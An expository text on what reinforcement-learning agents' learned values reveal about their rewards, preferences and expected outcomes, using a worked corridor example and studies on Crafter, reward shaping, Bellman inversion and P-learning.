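In some tasks, the reward divides naturally into parts. For example, a program that controls traffic on a computer network may earn reward for sending data quickly and lose it for delays and lost data.

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total value, and it must use that same action when it updates each part. Otherwise each part would be calculated for a different course of action, and the parts would no longer add up to the value of anything the agent could do.

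Reward decomposition can distinguish two cases that local maxima cannot. When the corridor agent earns 3 points for picking up the key, cell 2 without the key is a local maximum worth 9.56 both when the door is locked and the agent needs the key, and when the door is open and the agent doesn't need it. The table splits the value of each of the two moves from that cell into a part from the key and a part from the prize.

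| Move from cell 2, no key | Door locked: key | Door locked: prize | Door open: key | Door open: prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the key | 3.00 | 6.56 | 3.00 | 6.56 |
| Right | 2.43 | 5.31 | 0.00 | 8.10 |
| Advantage of going left | +0.57 | +1.25 | +3.00 | −1.54 |

With the door locked, going left is better for both parts, since the agent must fetch the key anyway and turning right only delays it. With the door open, the agent still goes left, but it gives up 1.54 of the prize's value. An observer can see that it makes the detour for the 3 points. Juozapaitis and colleagues explain choices this way, by subtracting one action's parts from another's. They also look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In the open corridor, that set contains only the key.

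In experiments by Septon and colleagues, bar charts of these values helped people rank agents' priorities. But the method can only separate things that earn reward. In the original corridor, where the key earns nothing, all the value of fetching it is credited to the prize, and the key has no column of its own. The result also depends on how the designer groups the rewards. If the rewards for the key and the prize both counted as "progress", the breakdown would no longer show the difference between the two corridors.

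### Separating what will happen from what it is worth

*Successor features*, which Barreto and colleagues (2017) developed in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, go a step further. The designer lists events or quantities that might matter, and describes the reward as a weighted sum of them. The agent then learns how much of each to expect in future, with later occurrences counted for less. If ψᵢ(s,a) is the expected discounted amount of the i-th feature and wᵢ is its weight in the reward, then

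Q(s,a) = Σ wᵢψᵢ(s,a)

For the original corridor, the list could be picking up the key, passing through the door and falling into the pit, with weights of 0, 10 and −10. For going left from cell 2 without the key, the expected amounts are 1.00, 0.66 and 0. The weighted sum is 6.56, the same as in the original table, but an observer can now see that the agent expects to pick up the key and that doing so earns no reward. The key may therefore be a means to something else, though it could equally be a side effect of the route. The observer would still have to check whether the agent can reach the prize without it.

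This works only if the designer has chosen suitable features. In the mining game, no pair of weights for "diamond present" and "pickaxe present" can produce a reward that requires both. The designer would have to know about the combination in advance and add "both present" to the list of features.

Since the weights are separate, we can change them and recalculate the action values. The expected amounts still belong to the policy the agent learned under the old weights, so the new values measure how much the old behaviour would earn under the new reward. They may not show what an agent trained on that reward would do. In the corridor with the open door, suppose we raise the key's reward from 3 points to 20. From cell 4 without the key, the old agent would always head for the door, even after a step to the left, so its expected amount of the key is 0. Recalculating with the new weight gives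 10 for going through the door and 8.10 for going left. An agent retrained on the new reward would value going left at 21.51, because it would go back for the key first. The recalculated values therefore rank the door higher, even though going left is the better move under the new reward.

Reward decomposition and successor features separate an agent's own values into parts only if they are built in during training. An ordinary Q-learner stores only the total, so an observer who finds 9.56 in its table cannot tell whether it is 3.00 plus 6.56 or some other sum. An observer who can run the trained agent and record each kind of reward separately can train a second model to predict how much of each will follow an action. Those predictions describe the results of the agent's policy, and they may differ from the estimates the agent uses to choose its actions.

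## Does a high value mean that the agent wants to be in that state?

A value is a forecast of the rewards still to come, given how the agent will behave. In the corridor, the highest-valued state is cell 4 with the key, at 10.00, and the agent leaves it at once. In cell 5, where the agent has just collected the only prize it was trained to get, the value is 0.

In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas uses a cup of coffee to explain the difference between reward and value. Haas describes reward, unlike value, as the intrinsic desirability of a state or action. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has a high value for someone who will go on to brew and drink the coffee.

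### What else goes into the number

The prize in the corridor is always 10 points, but the value of a state also depends on how far away the prize is, which is why cell 1 with the key is worth only 7.29. The value can also depend on the time left. If every run ended after a fixed number of moves, cell 3 with the key would be worth 9.00 with two moves left and 0 with only one. If the agent can earn some rewards only once, the value depends on which of them it has already collected. The value also depends on the agent's skill. If an agent tossed a coin in cell 4 to choose between the door and the pit, its value there would be 0, even though the prize is one step away.

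In larger tasks, a state's value can depend heavily on the agent's skill. *SCALAR* (2026) describes a survival game in which every map contains at least one diamond. Most of the standard agents tested mined one in only 35–40% of episodes, because finding it takes longer than they usually survive. A correct value for such an agent should count the diamond at well below its full reward.

### When a higher value does show a preference

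Values do show a preference in one case. Suppose two actions earn the same immediate reward and lead with certainty to two different states. A greedy agent will take the action that leads to the state with the higher value. But this holds only when the agent can choose between the two states at that moment, which it can't do for most pairs of states in a table.

Whether such a preference is a desire depends on what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The corridor agent nearly has this disposition towards the key, since it heads for cell 1 whenever it lacks the key. But the state it reaches there has the lowest value of the four states with the key. The agent's behaviour depends on the differences between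 action values within a state, not on their overall level.

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Reward fits that description better than value does, because if the prize disappeared, further training would bring the value of every state in the corridor down to 0. A third kind of theory holds that to desire something is for it to appear good. This might better support reading values as desires, since a value is at least an estimate of how good the agent's prospects are. But on this reading, the same state would appear good to a competent agent and bad to a clumsy one, even if both were trained on the same reward.

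### The same cliff with two sets of values

Sutton and Barto's textbook has an example of two agents that learn different values from the same rewards. Each agent has to cross a grid from a start square to a goal square, with a cliff between them along the bottom edge. Every ordinary move gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. There is no discounting, and both agents take a random action 10% of the time to explore.

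One agent uses Q-learning. The other uses *Sarsa*, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces to work by Rummery and Niranjan in 1994. Where Q-learning's update uses the value of the best next action, Sarsa's uses the value of the action a′ that the agent actually takes, even if that action is random:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Q-learning's values therefore describe an agent that never explores. Such an agent can safely walk along the edge, and a square on the edge is worth 1 point more than the square above it because it is one move closer to the goal.

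Sarsa's values include the reward lost through exploring. With four possible moves, an agent on the edge steps off by accident 2.5% of the time. In the usual version, the cliff is ten squares long, so the agent gets past it without falling only about 78% of the time and loses about 29 points to falls, on average, before it succeeds. Going round by the top of the grid takes only four extra moves. The Sarsa agent therefore learns lower values along the edge and stays away from it.

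*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the same contrast between agents that act at random 30% of the time. UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021) gives learned values for a different small grid, with rewards of 10 for a prize and −100 for a hazard. After 40 million iterations, the six values shown ranged from 17.5 to 26.8 for Q-learning and from 6.8 to 15.6 for a Sarsa agent that acted greedily 80% of the time.

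The two agents' values differ because they are based on different assumptions about future behaviour. An observer who read the values as desires would wrongly conclude that the agents wanted different things. If exploration gradually stops, both methods arrive at the same values.

The corridor's values also change when they account for exploration. If the agent acts at random a tenth of the time, the value of cell 4 with the key falls from 10.00 to 9.25. Without the key, it falls from 5.31 to 4.15, because the agent may fall into the pit before it reaches the prize.

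### Changing one part of a state at a time

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied what a learned value depends on by editing one part of a state and reading the critic's value again (*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*). They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic method, to train an agent to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent played in Craftax-Classic, a fast implementation of Crafter introduced in *Craftax* (2024).

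In Crafter, the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. It also has to eat, drink and sleep to stay healthy. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time in an episode that it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe or mining a diamond. It also gets a reward of 0.1 for every health point it recovers and −0.1 for every health point it loses. The discount factor is 0.99.

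Naderi and colleagues froze the agent's networks after 10 billion steps of training and recorded 10,000 new episodes. The agent mined a diamond in 35.0% of them. The researchers then edited selected states and checked whether the critic ranked the versions as the rules of the game would suggest.

Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. The diamond test used four versions of the state just before the agent mined its first diamond in an episode, covering every combination of having or lacking the pickaxe and the diamond. It excluded 21 states in which the agent had the materials to make a new pickaxe. In 3,330 of the remaining 3,483 states (95.6%), the critic gave the highest value to the version with both items. A random ranking would put that version first a quarter of the time.

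| Test | Expected result | States | Critic agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Highest value with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron | Highest value with both iron and a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Plant | Ripe plant valued above an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Water | Visible water adds most value when health and drink are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| Food | A visible cow adds most value when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.2% |

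The critic had evidently learned when a reward can be obtained. If it had only associated diamonds with reward, removing the pickaxe would have made little difference. Naderi and colleagues go further and say that the critic contains a model of the world. The diamond test is weaker evidence for that, because a network would also pass if it had only learned that reward soon follows when a diamond and an iron pickaxe appear together.

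They also point out that the diamond test covers only diamonds within immediate reach, in episodes where the agent succeeded. The plant test is similarly limited to whether the agent can eat the plant now, since an unripe plant may ripen later.

The water and food tests show that the value of an object can change while the reward function stays the same. Water adds more to the value when the agent is thirsty and in poor health. An observer who averaged over all these states would get a single figure for how much the agent values water, but that figure would depend on how often the agent had been thirsty.

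### Why tools lower the value

The critic's estimates start high at the beginning of an episode, fall quickly and then stay close to zero. In the episode that Naderi and colleagues plot, the agent had completed almost every achievement except the diamond by step 300, and most of the available reward was gone. The value rose again only briefly, when the agent found a diamond at step 610.

The agent has no memory, so the critic has to estimate its progress from the current observation. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) lists the 1,345 numbers that make up an observation in Craftax-Classic. They describe the nearby terrain and creatures, 12 inventory entries, the agent's health, food, drink and energy, the direction it faces, the light level and whether it is asleep. None of them records past achievements, but the inventory can serve as a record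 of progress, because an agent that holds a stone pickaxe must already have earned the point for making one.

To test whether the critic uses the inventory in this way, Naderi and colleagues took two observations from each of the 10,000 episodes, one a fifth of the way through and one four fifths through, and swapped their inventories. In 89.1% of the pairs, the late inventory lowered the value in both the early and late surroundings.

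At this stage of training, the agent made a wood pickaxe and a stone pickaxe in every test episode, and an iron pickaxe in 96.6% of them, so its learned values don't show that it dislikes its tools.

The same thing happens in the corridor if picking up the key earns 3 points. The agent still fetches the key, but cell 2 is worth 9.56 without it and 8.10 with it. Without that reward, having the key would raise the value of cell 2 from 6.56 to 8.10. Any reward above 1.54 makes the cell worth less with the key than without it, and the larger the reward, the more the agent seems to dislike having the key.

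The naive reading is right in one sense. If the corridor agent could spend one move putting the key back, and could do this only once, it would, because being in cell 2 without the key one move later is worth 0.9 × 9.56 = 8.60, compared with 8.10 for walking on to the door. But it would do this to earn the 3 points again, not because it dislikes keys.

### Episodes that ended in lava

Of the 10,000 Crafter episodes, 69.0% ended when the agent walked into lava. This happened in 78.0% of the episodes in which it had mined a diamond and 64.2% of the others. In 71.8% of the episodes that ended in lava, the critic's value was negative just before the agent entered it. At least one of food, drink and energy was at 2 or below, out of 9, in 99.2% of these episodes, although the agent had full health in 57.2%.

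Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the rewards. Lava ends the episode without a negative reward, while hunger and thirst give the agent a reward of -0.1 for each point of health it loses. Recovering a point earns the 0.1 back, but discounting makes the later reward worth less, so an agent that loses a point now and recovers it ten steps later is about 0.01 worse off. An agent with no achievements left to earn can therefore expect a slightly negative return from staying alive.

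Most of the episodes without a diamond also ended in lava, although the agent could still have earned a point by finding one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is more than about 230 steps away adds less than 0.1 to the value, so it counts for less than a point of health lost now. It counts for even less if the agent is likely to die before finding the diamond. So a low value late in the episode can reflect a long search and a poor chance of success, even though the reward for the diamond has not changed.

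A negative value only means that the critic predicts the agent will lose more reward than it gains, though Naderi and colleagues call states with negative values "depressed states" and compare the agent with people who have lost their reasons to live. Nor is it a direct estimate of what entering the lava is worth, because the correct value would be 0 if the agent were certain to step into lava on its next move. A negative value just before that step means either that the critic's estimate allowed for other moves or that it was wrong. To tell whether negative values predict these deaths, we would also need to know how often the value was negative when the agent stayed out of the lava.

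Setting the value of death at 0 affects whether an agent avoids or seeks it. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, but seeks it if all rewards are negative. Suppose one way of living earns 0.3 per step and another earns 0.1. Subtracting 0.4 from both leaves the first better than the second, but makes both worse than death, which is still worth 0. An observer therefore needs to know what reward the designer has attached to death to tell from the sign of a value how an agent regards being alive.

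Naderi and colleagues also trained a new agent with a penalty of −2 for any death, including in lava. This agent stopped ending episodes this way and became better at the two hardest achievements, mining a diamond and eating a ripe plant, even though their rewards hadn't changed. So the first agent's low late-game values partly reflected its habit of dying early.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because each agent had only one training run, and the learning rate fell over 10 billion steps for the new agent but over 100 billion for the original. Walking into lava is worth −2 for the new agent, so a value of −0.5 would no longer be a reason to walk into it.

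### What remains after a controlled comparison

The Crafter study also supports comparing two states that differ in only one respect, which is a better way to read values. Subtracting one value from the other removes whatever they have in common, such as rewards elsewhere on the map. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) makes the same case for controlled changes. If an agent just ends up in an unusual state, many things differ at once, and it is hard to tell which of them caused a change in its performance.

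In the original corridor, this method finds the key, which the outlier test and the local maxima missed. Giving the agent the key while it stays in cell 4 raises the value from 5.31 to 10.00. That difference of 4.69 is much larger than the key's Shapley value in the same state, which is 0.39 and depends on how often the agent visits each state.

Changing one feature can still affect the agent's prospects in several ways. A pickaxe raises the value of a state by making new rewards obtainable, but lowers it by showing that the agent has already earned some. The first effect is larger for an iron pickaxe beside a diamond, but Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that it usually isn't for common materials. Mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, yet the critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone alone. An observer who relied on this comparison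 would wrongly conclude that the critic had not learned what the pickaxe is for.

Removing something also means putting something else in its place. In the diamond and iron tests, the replacement was stone, which is not completely neutral because the agent can mine it.

An edited state may also be one the agent could never have reached, and a neural network's value estimates may be unreliable there. Witty and colleagues trained a deep Q-network to play Amidar, a game in which the player earns points by travelling along the lines of a grid. In one example, they filled in a single line before the game began. This left the agent at least as close to finishing the level, but it earned about a tenth of its usual reward. The network always overestimated the value of states outside its normal play.

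If the critic overestimated unfamiliar states, the diamond test would have been harder to pass, because the original state was expected to rank highest and the other three versions were edited. If it underestimated them, the test would have been too easy. The inventory swap is less vulnerable to such errors because it required one edited state to have a higher value than its original and the other to have a lower one. An error in the same direction for both would work against one of those two results.

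Even a perfect comparison would not separate ends from means, because the key adds 4.69 to the value of cell 4 although it earns no reward. Varying the door as well can help. Suppose the agent had trained with both locked and unlocked doors and could see which it faced. If the door were unlocked, cell 4 would be worth 10.00 with or without the key. The key would therefore add value only when the agent needed it to get through, which is good evidence that it is a means. The diamond test has the same form, since it varies both the pickaxe and the diamond.

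The diamond's value could come from the point for mining it or from something that follows. Naderi and colleagues suggest that a single number for each state may be too restrictive and that a structured vector of values would show more. With a single number, an observer would have to compare the values before and after the diamond is mined to work out how much reward came with it.

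## What could exact action values tell us about the reward?

An action value combines the reward for the next move with the rewards expected after it. If the values are exact and the observer knows where each action leads, rearranging the Bellman equation separates the two:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(next state)]

Here r(s,a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. In the corridor, stepping through the door has a value of 10.00 and ends the episode, so its reward must be 10. Moving from cell 3 to cell 4 with the key has a value of 9.00 and leads to a state with a value of 10.00, so its reward is 9.00 − 0.9 × 10.00 = 0. For the move that picks up the key, the same calculation gives 6.56 − 0.9 × 7.29, which is also 0. All sixteen values give rewards of +10 for the door, −10 for each pit move and 0 for the other thirteen moves.

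This calculation reveals the prize, which the outlier test did not detect, and shows that the key carries no reward of its own. But the observer has to know the discount factor, γ. Someone who assumed that γ was 1 would infer a penalty of 0.66 to 1.00 for each of the five moves before the door. The observer also has to know whether the values are for a greedy agent or, like Sarsa's, for one that explores.

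### What stays open when the observer knows the environment

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved how much of the reward this method can recover. They consider environments with finitely many states, where the reward can depend on the state, the action and the next state. If the observer knows the environment's *dynamics* (the probability of each next state after each action), exact action values determine the expected reward of every action in every state, but not how the reward varies with the next state.

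Suppose the corridor agent fails to grab the key half the time. One designer gives it 3 points when it gets the key, and another gives it 3 points when it misses. The expected reward for trying is 1.5 in both cases, so the action values are identical under the two rewards. This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

The action values also don't determine the reward for transitions that never happen. While the door is locked, an agent without the key cannot pass through it, so its action values are compatible with any reward for doing so. If someone then unlocked the door, an observer who assumed that reward depends only on state and action would predict a reward of 0 for moving right from cell 4 without the key, because that move earned 0 when the agent bumped into the door. The true reward would be 10. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that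 wherever a new environment's dynamics differ from the old one's, any expected reward in the new environment is perfectly consistent with the old action values.

A record of the total reward from each episode can supply some of this missing information. In the unreliable key example, it would show whether the 3 points came with successes or failures. Skalse and colleagues describe action values and episode returns as complementary for this reason.

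### When the observer does not know where actions lead

Action values alone don't rule out any environment dynamics. For any dynamics, we can define the reward as Q(s,a) − γE[V(next state)], with the expectation taken under those dynamics. Q then satisfies the Bellman equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Q gives the exact action values for that environment and reward.

For example, an observer who wrongly thought that the corridor's door was unlocked would infer a reward of 4.78 for going through it without the key, and nothing in the table would contradict this. In the extreme case, an observer who assumed that every action ends the episode would infer that each action's reward equals its value. Walking towards the door would then appear to have almost as large a reward as going through it. Anyone who reads high action values as rewards is making this assumption.

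### Changing the values without changing the behaviour

Even an observer who recovers the training reward correctly can misjudge what matters to the agent's choices. Designers sometimes add rewards to speed up learning, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing the optimal policy. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each move

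F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over a run of moves, these additions cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, discounted by one step, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The terms in Φ(s₁) disappear, and so does every later term, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The return from a state therefore changes by the same amount whatever the agent does next, which means that

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the action value under the new reward. All the actions in a state shift together, so the best one stays the best.

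Suppose we set the potential to −20 in the corridor's starting state (cell 3, without the key) and to 0 everywhere else. The agent then receives 20 points each time it leaves that state and loses 18 each time it returns. It cannot profit by going back and forth, because the 20 points for leaving again come one move after the loss, and discounting makes them worth only 18 at the time of the loss. The optimal agent still takes the same six moves, but the outlier test gives different results.

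| Move | Original value | Original z-score | New value | New z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left from the start | 5.90 | 0.21 | 25.90 | 2.09 |
| Right from the start | 4.78 | 0.01 | 24.78 | 1.97 |
| Through the door | 10.00 | 0.92 | 10.00 | 0.31 |
| Into the pit | −10.00 | −2.56 | −10.00 | −1.93 |

With λ at 2, the rule now flags the first move to the left as a high outlier and no longer flags the pit. The starting state also becomes a local maximum, since it is worth 25.90 and its neighbours are worth 6.56 and 5.31. Inverting the Bellman equation would correctly show that leaving the start earns 20 points. But an agent that begins there gets those 20 points whatever it does, so they do not explain any of its choices.

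Measures that compare actions within a state don't have this problem. The gap in value between the best and worst actions, which Amir and Amir use to find important states, is still 1.12 at the start and 20.00 in cell 4 with the key.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) emphasises that the potential must be 0 wherever an episode ends. No later move could cancel a nonzero potential there. If cell 5 had a potential of −20, going through the door would earn 10 − 18 = −8, and the agent would do better to walk up and down forever.

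Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward preserves the optimal policy in every environment. For example, the 3 points for picking up the key change the optimal move in cell 2 when the door is open.

### What advantages and behaviour leave open

Potential-based shaping changes the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't change their advantages. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when the dynamics are known, exact advantages leave all the ambiguity about the reward that exact action values do, and also can't distinguish rewards that differ by potential-based shaping. Advantages can therefore fail to show whether the agent values something as an end or as a means.

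Suppose that the potential is 10 in every state where the agent has the key, and 0 elsewhere. Picking up the key now earns 9 points, each ordinary move with the key loses 1 point, and going through the door earns 10 − 10 = 0. In effect, the designer has moved the reward from the door to the key and added a penalty for holding the key. Every advantage is the same as in the original corridor, and the agent still goes through the door, because leaving ends the penalty. The highest action value in the table is now 6.56, for the move that picks up the key. An observer could tell from the full action values which of the two rewards the agent was trained on, but not from the advantages alone.

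Someone who sees only the optimal actions knows even less, because any reward that makes those actions optimal would fit. For instance, adding 3 points for the key raises the loss from turning right in cell 2 from 1.25 to 1.82. This changes the advantages, but the agent still turns left.

| What the observer knows exactly, besides the dynamics | What remains unknown about the reward | Could picking up the key earn a reward? |
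|---|---|---|
| Action values | How it is divided among possible next states | No |
| Advantages | That, and any potential-based shaping | Yes, if holding the key has a cost |
| Optimal actions | That, and how much worse the other actions are | Yes, for example 3 points |

The answers in the last column are for the original corridor, where each action has only one possible result.

An agent that chooses better actions more often but sometimes picks worse ones can reveal more through its behaviour than one that always chooses the best. If its action probabilities follow a known formula based on the advantages, an observer can calculate the advantages from how often the agent chooses each action. This narrows down the reward as much as knowing the advantages directly would.

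Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on how the reward will be used. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behaviour, often so that a machine can imitate an expert. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the inferred reward need not match the expert's real intentions if it only has to help with imitation, but must match them if the aim is to understand the expert's motives. For the same reason, two rewards that differ only by shaping are interchangeable for someone who wants a working corridor agent, but not for someone who wants to know whether its designer rewarded it for the key or the prize.

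### Initial values can act like shaping

An agent's action values can contain something like a shaping reward even if its designer never added one. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares two Q-learners. One receives shaping rewards based on a potential Φ. The other receives only the original rewards, but each of its initial action values is higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both have the same experiences, every update changes their values by the same amount. This is because the second learner's higher starting values add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to its update, which equals the shaping reward the first learner receives.

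Most agents choose their actions according to the differences between action values in a state, so the two learners also choose each action with the same probability. But their tables always differ wherever the potential is not 0. In the corridor with a potential of −20 at the start, the learner that receives the shaping rewards begins with a value of 0 for the first move left and ends with 25.90. The other learner begins with −20 and ends with 5.90. Their values for that move differ by 20 at every stage of learning.

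Setting all the initial values to the same number c acts like subtracting (1 − γ)c from the reward for every ordinary move and c from the reward for ending the episode. In the corridor, a learner whose values all start at 10 behaves like one that starts at 0, loses 1 point per move and gets nothing for reaching the prize. For the two Frogger agents whose values started at 5,000, this hidden penalty was large. The effect of the initial values fades with enough training, whereas a shaping reward changes the values permanently.

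*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because the two learners need the same sequence of experiences. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds for agents that store their action values in tables, since learners that choose actions with the same probabilities will have the same experiences on average. Müller and Kudenko note that the equivalence fails if the potential changes during training. It therefore does not apply to VRAIL, which keeps refitting the formula it uses as a potential.

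Leaving the optimal policy unchanged also doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn it. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a 25 × 25 grid. They used the optimal state values as the potential, so every optimal move earned 0 and every other move earned less. When all the action values started at 0, the agent soon learned a good route. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on one after 100,000 training steps.

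### Can values show what the agent expects to happen?

Besides the reward, an observer might want to know which future states a value is based on. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, call these the agent's *intended outcomes* and argue that an observer cannot in general recover them from action values after training.

The proof uses a small environment without discounting. An agent first goes up or down, to an upper or a lower state, and neither move earns a reward. It then goes up or down again, earning 2 if it repeats its first direction and 1 if it switches. Both first moves have a value of 2, so the starting state has a value of 2 whichever route the agent expects to take.

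This example also rules out a cleverer reading of the whole table. Suppose we change the environment so that the first move up leads to the lower state and the first move down leads to the upper one. Every action value and every reward stays the same, but each first move now leads to a different future.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with state values. On a number line where the agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches its goal, the value of a position depends only on its distance from the goal. A position therefore has the same value whether the goal is one step to the left or one step to the right, although the agent must move in opposite directions in the two cases.

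Yau and colleagues state their theorem for any environment with more than one optimal policy. This is too broad, because their proof shows only that recovery can fail, not that it always does. If two buttons open the same door, an observer can still work out what follows, whichever one the agent presses. Yau and colleagues' example also does not apply where no two futures have the same value.

Their solution is to record the missing information during training. Alongside each action value, the agent learns a *belief map*, H(s,a), which lists how often it expects to visit every state-action pair from then on, with later visits counted for less. After each move, the agent updates the map in the same way as the value:

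H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [ 1₍s,a₎ + γH(s′,b\*) − H(s,a) ]

The term 1₍s,a₎ is a list with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 for the others, and b\* is the action with the highest value in the next state s′. If the map and the values both start at zero, multiplying each pair's expected visits by its reward and adding these up gives exactly Q(s,a) at every stage of training.

For a fully trained corridor agent at the start, the map for going left has six entries above 0.

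| Move | Expected discounted visits | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 3, no key: left | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cell 2, no key: left | 0.90 | 0 |
| Cell 1, key: right | 0.81 | 0 |
| Cell 2, key: right | 0.73 | 0 |
| Cell 3, key: right | 0.66 | 0 |
| Cell 4, key: right | 0.59 | 10 |

The weighted sum is 5.90, which is the value of the first move. As with successor features, an observer can see that the agent expects to fetch the key, but not whether the key is a means or a side effect, so "intended outcome" is too strong a name for most entries.

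The maps can be more informative than watching the agent, because they show the beliefs behind its values, even when those beliefs are wrong. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experiences. Its belief map overstated the risk of going bust after taking another card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. In the Taxi game, the maps for the two best actions showed two different but equally good routes, an example of the ambiguity in their proof.

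A belief map needs an entry for every state-action pair for each action value, so even the corridor's sixteen action values require 256 entries. For larger problems, Yau and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the maps. The guarantee does not hold for these estimates because the networks start with random values instead of zeros. The researchers consider the method best suited to small problems that are easy to picture.

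### Recovering the environment from known rewards

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) recovers the environment from a trained agent's values without recording anything extra during training. It assumes that the observer knows the reward and the policy but not the dynamics. In its set-up, the reward depends on the state the agent enters, as in the corridor.

In the simplest case, each action has a single certain result. For every state the agent might enter, the observer adds the reward for entering it to γ times that state's value. The action leads to the state whose total matches the action value.

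| State entered | Reward plus 0.9 × value |
|---|---|
| Cell 2, no key | 5.90 |
| Cell 3, no key | 5.31 |
| Cell 4, no key | 4.78 |
| Cell 1, key | 6.56 |
| Cell 2, key | 7.29 |
| Cell 3, key | 8.10 |
| Cell 4, key | 9.00 |
| Cell 5 (prize) | 10.00 |
| Pit | −10.00 |

Going left from cell 2 without the key has a value of 6.56, which matches only cell 1 with the key, so the observer can conclude that this move picks up the key. Going right from cell 4 without the key has a value of 4.78, which matches only staying put, so the door must be locked. The observer can identify the right next state from each of the sixteen action values. They can then reconstruct the agent's whole route, including the detour for the key, by following the highest action value from each state to the next. This route is the kind of outcome that Yau and colleagues wanted to recover.

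The method fails when two states have the same total, as in Yau and colleagues' example, where the upper and lower states both total 2. Letcher and colleagues proved that such ties almost never occur if the rewards are chosen at random, but designers rarely choose them that way. For example, in a maze with one prize and no other rewards, all squares at the same distance from the prize have the same value. Letcher and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the rewards before training, which breaks the ties.

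When actions have random outcomes, the action values for a single reward generally don't determine the environment's dynamics. The Bellman equation gives only one equation for each state-action pair, but the unknowns are the probabilities of all the possible next states. An agent trained on several goals has a separate set of action values for each goal, and each set adds another equation for each pair. Letcher and colleagues proved that action values for as many randomly chosen rewards as there are states almost always determine the dynamics. Fewer rewards are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. With only one reward, the action values may not be enough even if they are known for every policy and discount factor.

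The *P-learning* algorithm holds the action values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until it fits them. Q-learning does the reverse, adjusting the values to fit the environment. If several models fit the values equally well, the one P-learning finds depends on its initial guess.

Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, using an agent trained to move its fingertip to four target positions. The agent's values were inaccurate, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the error of the recovered model was only 0.00012. They then trained new policies entirely inside that model. These policies performed almost optimally in the real task, even when the goal was to reach a certain speed and the original agent had learned only about positions.

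In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, one agent was trained to reach target positions and another to reach target speeds. The environment models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true environment. So agents with quite different goals can contain nearly the same information about how the world works, and nearly the same mistakes.

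These results answer much of Yau and colleagues' argument. An observer can often recover an agent's intended outcomes after training if they know the rewards and there are no ties, or if they have values for enough different goals. The observer still can't tell from the values which of two equally good routes the agent will take, and P-learning needs the policy as an input. Letcher and colleagues also have not tested it in very large environments with finitely many states.

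The larger problem for someone trying to discover an agent's goals is that P-learning needs the reward to recover the dynamics. Inverting the Bellman equation would give the reward, but only if we already know the dynamics, and one set of values cannot supply both. If the agent was trained on many goals, an observer might be able to recover the dynamics from the values for goals with known rewards, then use those dynamics to find the unknown reward for another goal.

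### How one wrong value creates false rewards

All these inversions subtract one value from another, so they are sensitive to small errors. Suppose the corridor agent's values are correct except for moving right from cell 1 with the key, which it values at 8.29 instead of 7.29. The recovered reward for that move is 1 instead of 0. Cell 1 with the key now appears to be worth 8.29, so the recovered reward falls by 0.9 for each of the three moves that lead there: bumping into the wall in cell 1, moving left from cell 2 with the key, and picking up the key. An observer would wrongly infer that the designer penalised the agent for fetching the key.

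An error in the value of an action that is not the best in its state does less damage. If the agent valued one of the pit moves at −9 instead of −10, the recovered reward for that move would be wrong by 1, but the other recovered rewards would not change.

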